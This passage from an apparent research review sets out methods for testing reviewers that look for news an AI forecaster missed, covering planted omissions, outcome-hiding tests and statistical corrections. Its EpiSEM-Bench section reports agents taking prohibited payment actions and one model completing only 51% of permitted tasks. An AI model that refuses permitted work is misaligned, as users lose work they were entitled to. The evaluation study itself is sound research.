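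*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditForecast, which produces a good record of the reasoning behind a forecast. The forecaster starts with a base probability and lists other relevant factors, each with its evidence and a number by which to multiply the odds. For the question of whether Apple shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026, it calculated a base probability of 23.6%. Weak stock-index futures (0.85), earlier failures to stay above $300 (0.78) and strong company results (1.12) brought the forecast to about 19%. A user can ask the reviewer to propose a multiplier for anything it lists as missing, which makes the claim specific enough to test.

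Cao and colleagues ran a check much like a missed-news check on these reports. A language model with web search and access to the outcome reconstructed what had happened, listed missing factors and judged whether evidence for each was obtainable at the time of the forecast. On stock-price questions, the forecaster had captured 74% of the factors and missed 26% that the reviewer considered obtainable. The researchers don't describe checking those judgements against dated articles, so the 26% is only the reviewer's judgement, made with access to the outcome.

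The forecaster had already found the news behind some of those factors but failed to use it. For example, about half of the stock forecasts for 22 April 2026 didn't list a ceasefire involving Iran as a factor, though the forecaster's search summaries often mentioned it. The forecaster writes these summaries itself, so when one doesn't mention the ceasefire, you would need a full search log to tell whether the search failed to return the story or the forecaster read it and left it out.

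Forecast-Dojo can save the forecaster's searches and their results. In one mode, the forecaster also keeps a notebook of evidence. Each entry records a claim, the outcomes it supports or rules out, the date of the evidence and a note on the source. In the sample notebook, a regulator opens a review on 12 May and the evidence is dated 13 May, so the event and the report have separate dates. When new evidence overrides an entry, the forecaster marks it as superseded instead of deleting it, so a reviewer can see what the forecaster believed at each stage.

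Ye and colleagues estimated how much new evidence had appeared between two forecasts of the same question by counting, for each model, the newly dated entries in the other models' notebooks. Brier scores improved by an average of 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the most new evidence and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least.

The same comparison could supply candidates for a missed-news check. If several forecasters recorded an item before the cut-off and one did not, that item is worth examining, and those who recorded it did not know the outcome when they chose it. But the models write the entries and can get the dates wrong. Ye and colleagues also warn that this method cannot find evidence that no model retrieved. If every forecaster searches for electricity demand and none looks for smelters, the operator's notice won't appear in any notebook.

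## A missed-news check whose accuracy can be measured

None of the missed-news systems described so far has a reported detection rate, false-alarm rate or precision for its reviewer. A tester could measure all three by giving the reviewer test cases with known answers and making it commit to its own answers before it learns the outcome. This procedure is a proposal. Its parts come from separate studies, several of them outside forecasting, and nobody has tested them together.

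### Rating the news before seeing the outcome

Take Sunday's electricity forecast for New South Wales again, and suppose the forecaster predicted average demand of 6,900 megawatts. The check begins with a program that discards every article the forecaster couldn't have read by the cut-off time and every article it did read. A language model then goes through the facts in the remaining articles, looking for any that the forecaster already had in another form:

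> You will see one fact from a news article and all the material the forecaster received. If the material states the whole fact, quote the passage. If it states only part of the fact, quote that part and name the missing detail. Otherwise answer "absent".

The program confirms that each quotation really appears in the forecaster's input, then discards the facts that the input fully covers.

Next, the reviewer rates the remaining articles one at a time. It doesn't receive the actual demand or the forecast error.

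> A forecaster used the attached information to predict average demand of 6,900 megawatts on Sunday. It did not receive the article below, which was available at the time. In which direction, and by how many megawatts, should the article have changed the forecast? For most articles, the right answer is "no change."

The tester sets a threshold beforehand, such as 1% of demand, or 69 megawatts, and an article counts as a flag if its rating reaches that threshold. If no article does, the reviewer's answer is that the forecaster missed nothing.

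The program saves these ratings before it reveals the outcome. The reviewer then gets a final prompt:

> Actual demand averaged 6,600 megawatts, 300 below the forecast. Your earlier ratings are attached and will stay on record. Would you now rate any article differently? For each change, give the old rating, the new rating and the reason. "No changes" is a normal answer. If the recorded demand looks wrong, say so.

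A flag that appears only after the outcome could come from hindsight or from a good idea that the error prompted. It should pass a re-forecast test on other forecasts before it goes into the selection rules.

Asking for a size in megawatts makes each rating a small prediction that the tester can score. Let s be the change the reviewer suggested and e the actual demand minus the forecast. Over many forecasts, the tester fits

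e = a + b·s

If b is close to 1, the ratings were right on average, and if it is close to 0, they were unrelated to the errors. Suppose the reviewer suggested lowering 50 forecasts by 200 megawatts each. If those forecasts turned out 120 megawatts too high on average, and the other forecasts had an average error of zero, then b is 0.6. The flags were right about the direction on average but overstated the effect. This method works on real forecasts without an answer key, but it doesn't show which of the 50 flags were right.

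Rating articles separately can miss those that matter only together. For example, one article might report that a town's main power line is closed for repairs, and another that its backup line has failed. The method also takes many model calls, since 1,000 forecasts with 100 unseen articles each need 100,000 ratings. A cheaper model could discard the obviously irrelevant articles first, but any relevant article it discards should count as a miss for the whole check.

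### Planting omissions

A *planted omission* is an item that the tester deliberately withholds from the forecaster. The tester prepares three kinds of cases:

| What the tester withholds | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| An article that matters | Flag that article |
| An article that doesn't matter | Nothing was missed |
| Nothing | Nothing was missed |

The tester finds articles that matter by running the forecaster several times with each candidate article and several times without it, as Sarfati and colleagues did. The forecaster has to be reasonably steady, unlike the DeepSeek model in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, whose forecasts sometimes jumped between 0% and 100%.

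A baseless rumour can also change a forecast, so the tester needs evidence that this type of article reduces error across many comparable forecasts.

Even when the tester withholds no articles, the forecaster may already have missed an important one. If a reviewer found it, the test would wrongly count that as a false alarm. One solution is to limit the unseen articles in these cases to ones the tester has already checked and found to have no effect.

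Synthetic data avoid both problems. Suppose a simulation produces Sunday demand that averages 7,000 megawatts, falls by 300 when a smelter shuts, and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 150. The tester writes an article announcing a shutdown and withholds it from the forecaster. A forecaster that predicts 7,000 megawatts on shutdown days will have an RMSE of about 335, compared with 150 for one that accounts for the shutdown. The tester knows, without having to estimate it, that the correct rating is "down 300 megawatts".

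Synthetic data is less realistic than real events from after the reviewer's training, because invented articles are probably clearer than real ones and a reviewer can't use what it knows about real companies. But with real events, the tester can only estimate how much each article mattered. It would make sense to use synthetic cases for most of the measurements and a smaller set of recent events to check that the results also apply to real news.

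### A related test for AI agents

*EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing design, although it tests agents on office and computing tasks and involves no forecasts or news. In one of its 300 tasks, a user asks the agent to pay a $42,800 bill. The agent shouldn't pay, because the person who approved the payment can only approve up to $30,000. In a twin version of the task, that limit is $50,000, so the agent should pay.

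The researchers removed facts from what the agent's tools return, drawing from 944 critical facts, such as the payment limit, and 419 irrelevant ones, such as the display label of a cost centre. A removed fact disappears from every tool response that would have shown it, and the remaining information stays true. In some runs, the agent could also query an audit tool that returns all the missing facts.

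The first three columns of figures show the share of tasks in which the agent took a prohibited action at least once. The last column shows how often it queried the audit tool and then acted correctly in both versions of a task.

| Model | All facts available | Critical facts removed | Removed, with audit tool | Asked and got both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.0% | 21.0% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
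| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 33.3% | 15.3% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.0% | 45.7% | 9.3% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.0% | 53.7% | 20.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.3% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 3.8% |

The difference between the first two columns looks larger than it is, because each task had one run with all the facts but several with facts removed, and one failure among those several was enough to count. GPT-6 Luna failed at least once in 21.0% of tasks, but its average failure rate across the runs with critical facts removed was 7.9%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 3.0%.

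These rates don't carry over to missed-news checks, because nobody told the agents that a fact might be missing, but the method of pairing each prohibited task with a permitted twin does. An agent that refuses every request never does anything prohibited, so only the permitted tasks show that it refuses too much. GPT-6 Luna, the most careful of the ten models tested, completed only 51.0% of the permitted tasks even when it had all the facts.

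A missed-news test could also use pairs of withheld articles that are identical except for one number. One version might announce the shutdown of a smelter that uses 300 megawatts, and the other the shutdown of a smelter that uses 3 megawatts. A reviewer that flags both is reacting to the word "smelter" rather than to the size of the effect.

### Showing, hiding and reversing the outcome

The tester can measure hindsight directly by giving the same forecast and articles to new sessions of the reviewer and changing only the information about the outcome. One session receives no outcome, one receives the true outcome from the start, and one receives a reversed outcome. If actual demand was 300 megawatts below the forecast, the reversed version puts it 300 above.

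The results below are invented. The top row shows how often the reviewer flags the withheld article, and the other two rows show how often it flags anything.

| What the tester withheld | Outcome hidden | Outcome shown | Outcome reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An article that matters | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| An article that doesn't matter | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Nothing | 20% | 35% | 35% |

With the outcome hidden, this reviewer has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. It flags something equally often whether the tester withheld an irrelevant article or nothing, so a missing article doesn't by itself trigger a flag.

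Showing the outcome raises the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by 15 percentage points each. Most forecasts may have no omission, and if 10% have one, precision falls from 25% to about 19%.

Reversing the outcome shows how much the flags depend on it. The article about the smelter is just as important if demand comes in high, but the reviewer flags such articles in 75% of cases when the outcome agrees with them and only 45% when it points the other way. A reviewer that judged articles only by what the forecaster could know would have the same detection rate in all three columns.

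With synthetic data, the tester doesn't have to give the reviewer a false outcome. In the simulation above, demand would exceed 7,000 megawatts by chance on about 2% of shutdown days, and the tester can pick one of those days.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar reversal in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They had seven models decide borderline customer requests for refunds, repairs and the like under written policies. Each model also saw three similar past cases with their recorded decisions. Changing only those decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points, Claude Haiku 5.5's by 28.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 11.0. The researchers found no clear effect for Claude Opus 5.5.

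Warning DeepSeek that past decisions "may have been recorded wrongly" cut the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points, but telling it not to rely on them cut the effect only to 29.1. This is another reason to hide the outcome from the reviewer at first instead of asking the reviewer to ignore it.

The past cases still affected the models' judgments when the recorded decisions were hidden. In all six Claude and GPT models, approvals were 13 to 41 points lower next to strong past cases than next to weak ones. A shower that runs cold after ten minutes seems minor beside a rental with no water at all. A reviewer reading about a state-wide blackout might underrate a smelter closure in the same way, so it should rate each article in a separate session.

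### How many flags are correct

Suppose the reviewer with a 60% detection rate and a 20% false-alarm rate checks 1,000 real forecasts, of which 100 have a material omission. It correctly flags 60 of those and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900, so 25% of its 240 flags are correct.

If half of the test cases contained a planted omission, the same reviewer's precision in the test would be 75%, so a tester shouldn't quote that figure for real forecasts. The detection and false-alarm rates carry over if the reviewer behaves the same way on real forecasts as on test cases.

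With real forecasts, nobody knows that 100 have an omission. The tester knows only that the reviewer flagged 24% of them. Let r be the unknown share with an omission, D the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and f the share flagged. Flags come from both kinds of forecast, so

f = rD + (1 − r)F

Solving for r gives

r = (f − F) / (D − F) = (0.24 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 10%

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 method from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. Unlike several other corrections, it stays accurate when the share of correct answers differs between the test cases and the real ones. In a test on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, its 95% intervals contained the true figure 95% to 99% of the time.

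Knowing r also gives the precision, rD/f, which is 25% here. It doesn't show which 60 of the 240 flags are correct.

The answer is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If F were really 24%, the corrected share would be zero, and if it were 16%, the share would be 18%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. For n real forecasts, m₀ clean test cases and m₁ planted omissions, the standard error of r is approximately

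√[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + r²D(1 − D)/m₁] / (D − F)

The next table applies this formula to the example with 1,000 real forecasts, leaving out a small adjustment that Lee and colleagues make.

| Clean test cases | Planted omissions | 95% interval for the share with an omission |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0% to 29% |
| 400 | 100 | 0% to 21% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1% to 19% |

With 100 test cases of each kind, about 86% of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate and only 2% from the detection rate. The best mix for estimating r is therefore about seven clean cases per planted omission. This is awkward because planted omissions are more interesting to build. Lee and colleagues' rule of thumb suggests only about two clean cases per omission, but it assumes a nearly perfect judge.

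Raising no false flags on a few clean cases is weak evidence of a low false-flag rate. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a program that labels faulty steps in an AI agent's work. The program raised no false flags in 21 clean cases, but the paper notes that the true rate could still be as high as 13%. A missed-news reviewer with that rate would raise 117 false flags on the 900 clean forecasts.

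The correction works best when D and F are far apart. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a model that judges whether two comments on a scientific paper are similar. The model correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so D − F was 0.84, about twice the figure for the invented reviewer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the two error rates for a film catalogue from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected percentages were below zero.

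Correcting a model's grades with error rates from another setting can make an estimate less accurate than the raw grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a model graded two smaller models' answers to biology questions. The first was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second. The raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The shared rates did not account for the grader being much worse at judging the first model's answers.

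The same could happen if a tester measured false alarms on electricity forecasts and then applied that rate to currency forecasts, so each subject needs its own clean cases. Suppose the reviewer's false-alarm rate is 20% for electricity but 30% for currencies, and the currency forecasts have no omissions. The reviewer would flag 30% of them, and the correction would wrongly estimate that 25% have omissions.

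### Reviewing the good forecasts too

Most systems review only forecasts that went badly, so they miss omissions in forecasts that turned out well. In the earlier invented example of events that a forecaster put at 10%, half of the forecasts with an omission looked fine because the event didn't happen, and a system that reviewed only surprises would never check them.

The reviewer can also use good forecasts to check whether a supposed warning sign is common. If complaints from union officials appear as often before forecasts that turned out well as before those that turned out badly, the reviewer shouldn't make a rule about such complaints.

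If reviewing every forecast would cost too much, the reviewer can check the worst ones and a random sample of the rest. Suppose it checks the 100 worst of 1,000 forecasts and a random 100 of the other 900. Each forecast in the random sample then represents nine. If the reviewer flags 51 of the worst and 21 of the sample, the estimated total is 51 + 9 × 21 = 240 flags, or 24% of all forecasts. This estimate is less precise than a full review, but it takes 200 reviews instead of 1,000, and the weighting keeps the worst forecasts from being overrepresented.

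Selecting bad forecasts also makes any fix look effective. An unusually large error is usually part bad luck, and the bad luck probably won't repeat. If errors average μ and consecutive errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected error after an error of e is approximately

μ + ρ(e − μ)

Suppose the average error on Sundays is 200 megawatts, and errors on consecutive Sundays have a correlation of 0.3. After a Sunday with an error of 440 megawatts, the expected error the next Sunday is 200 + 0.3 × 240 = 272 megawatts, which is 38% lower with no change to the forecaster. If a reviewer had added a rule about smelters after the first Sunday, people would probably credit it for the improvement.

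Comparing errors before and after the rules changed is therefore nearly useless when a bad forecast triggered the review. A better test is to apply the new rules after a random half of the bad forecasts and not after the rest. Errors will fall in both halves, and only the difference between the halves is due to the rules.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, but automated systems make mistakes when recording them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents decide the outcomes of 1,499 forecasting questions. A human expert then checked 100 of them and found four errors. Two outcomes should have been the opposite, and two questions had no valid answer because the required data didn't exist. The researchers estimated the error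 rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

That is good enough for comparing forecasters over many questions, but it is a much bigger problem for a missed-news check, because wrongly recorded outcomes are concentrated among the forecasts that look worst. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 1,000 events a probability of 5% each, so 50 happen and 950 don't. If 2% of outcomes are recorded backwards, the record will show 68 events as having happened, but 19 of those (28%) didn't, and a reviewer would be looking for missed warnings of them too.

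The 2% is based on two errors, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. But whenever surprises are rare, wrong outcomes will be concentrated among them.

Some kinds of mistake in Bosse and colleagues' study could easily recur. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. Answering it required searching a database, and the Gemini 3 Pro agents got it wrong after taking a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. A forecaster that rightly expected the sanctions would then look badly wrong.

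Asking several agents helps only partly. Three Gemini agents disagreed on just 131 of the 1,499 questions, and on their own they wouldn't have declared any question invalid. The expert's checks took an average of 13 minutes each, so checking only the 68 surprises would take about 15 hours, compared with more than 200 for all 1,000 outcomes. A missed-news system should probably have an expert check any surprising outcome before revealing it to the reviewer.

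*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent mistakes on physics tests into real model errors, grading errors and faulty questions, and counts only the real errors against the model. A missed-news check could use similar categories, so that an incorrectly recorded outcome isn't treated as evidence that the forecaster missed news.

### How well planted omissions represent real ones

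Work on AI agents gives some idea of how much a test with planted mistakes can overstate a reviewer's accuracy. When an agent fails at a long task, developers may ask a second model to find the step where it went wrong. Who&When is a collection of 184 such failures that arose naturally, and people marked the decisive step in each. A newer collection, Who&When Pro, contains mistakes that researchers planted.

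In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models on both collections. With a simple prompt, the models found the exact step in 15% to 18% of the natural failures and 68% to 72% of a sample of the planted ones. With DeFA, which traces how information passes from step to step, they found it in 49% to 53% of the natural failures and 76% to 80% of the planted ones. The two collections contain different tasks, which may explain part of the gap between natural and planted failures. Still, anyone who tested the simple prompt only on planted mistakes would have badly overestimated its accuracy on natural ones. *ReCast* (2026) reports similarly low accuracy, 11% to 32%, for models that check one step at a time on Who&When and another collection.

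Planting a mistake can leave traces unrelated to the mistake itself. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), one group of 311 agent logs had written reasoning up to and including the planted mistake and none after it. Choosing the last step with reasoning identified the mistake in 310 of them. Models trained on these logs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers filled in the missing reasoning.

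On another collection, a simple program that read the words of one step at a time found 65.7% of planted mistakes, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1. It found only 20.0% of natural mistakes, while GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. Part of the difference may come from the type of task.

Withheld news could leave similar traces. If the forecaster received every other article about electricity, the withheld one may be the only one left in the unseen pile, and the reviewer could find it by its subject alone. Adding unimportant electricity articles to the pile would help prevent this, and so would the smelter twins.

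A tester usually withholds an article that the selection system found, whereas a real omission is one the system missed, perhaps because its importance wasn't obvious. Planted omissions are therefore likely to be easier to detect than real ones, which would make the measured detection rate too high. To make the test harder, the tester could withhold articles that one selection system missed and another found.

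It also helps to compare the reviewer with a simple rule that uses almost none of the text. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always blaming a failure on the agent's last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. For missed news, the rule might be to flag the newest unseen article that mentions electricity. If the reviewer barely beats this rule, the test is too easy or the reviewer adds little.

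Naagarajan and Streif also replayed 596 failed runs and could confirm a single decisive step in only 11.1% of them. In most of the others, the agent gave up before finishing. Some bad forecasts probably aren't caused by a single missed article either, and an answer key made of planted omissions would not include them.

### Other evidence that a reviewer is accurate

Since planted omissions have these limits, a tester should also look at other evidence:

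| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted omissions | Detection and false-alarm rates against a known answer | Whether real omissions are harder to find |
| Human experts | Whether a flag makes sense to someone who knows the subject | Omissions the experts overlook, and their own hindsight |
| Agreement between reviewers | Whether a flag depends on one model's quirks | Mistakes the models share |
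| Better later forecasts | Whether acting on the flags helps | Whether particular flags were correct |

Experts are the best check on whether planted omissions resemble real ones. Like the reviewer, they should rate the articles before learning the outcome. Their judgements are expensive, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes expert labels for agent failures as often ambiguous. If a tester can afford many expert labels on real forecasts, estimating the omission rate directly from those labels may be better. On the chatbot votes, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven language-model judges, even after correction, gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

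Agreement between reviewers is easy to measure but also easy to overrate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that adding more judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. If k reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth only about 1.7 independent ones. Varying the prompt may help a little. In Bosse and colleagues' study, two agents with the same prompt disagreed 70 times, and each disagreed with a differently prompted agent 100 times or more. Using models from different companies would probably help more, but if they were all trained on text saying that strikes follow pay disputes, they may all flag the same irrelevant complaint.

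Most users ultimately want better forecasts, but forecasts can improve even when most flags are false, as in the earlier example with ten flags. When Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to write advice for an agent, the agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with advice from the standard method. Yet DeFA had named the wrong step in about half of the natural failures in Who&When.
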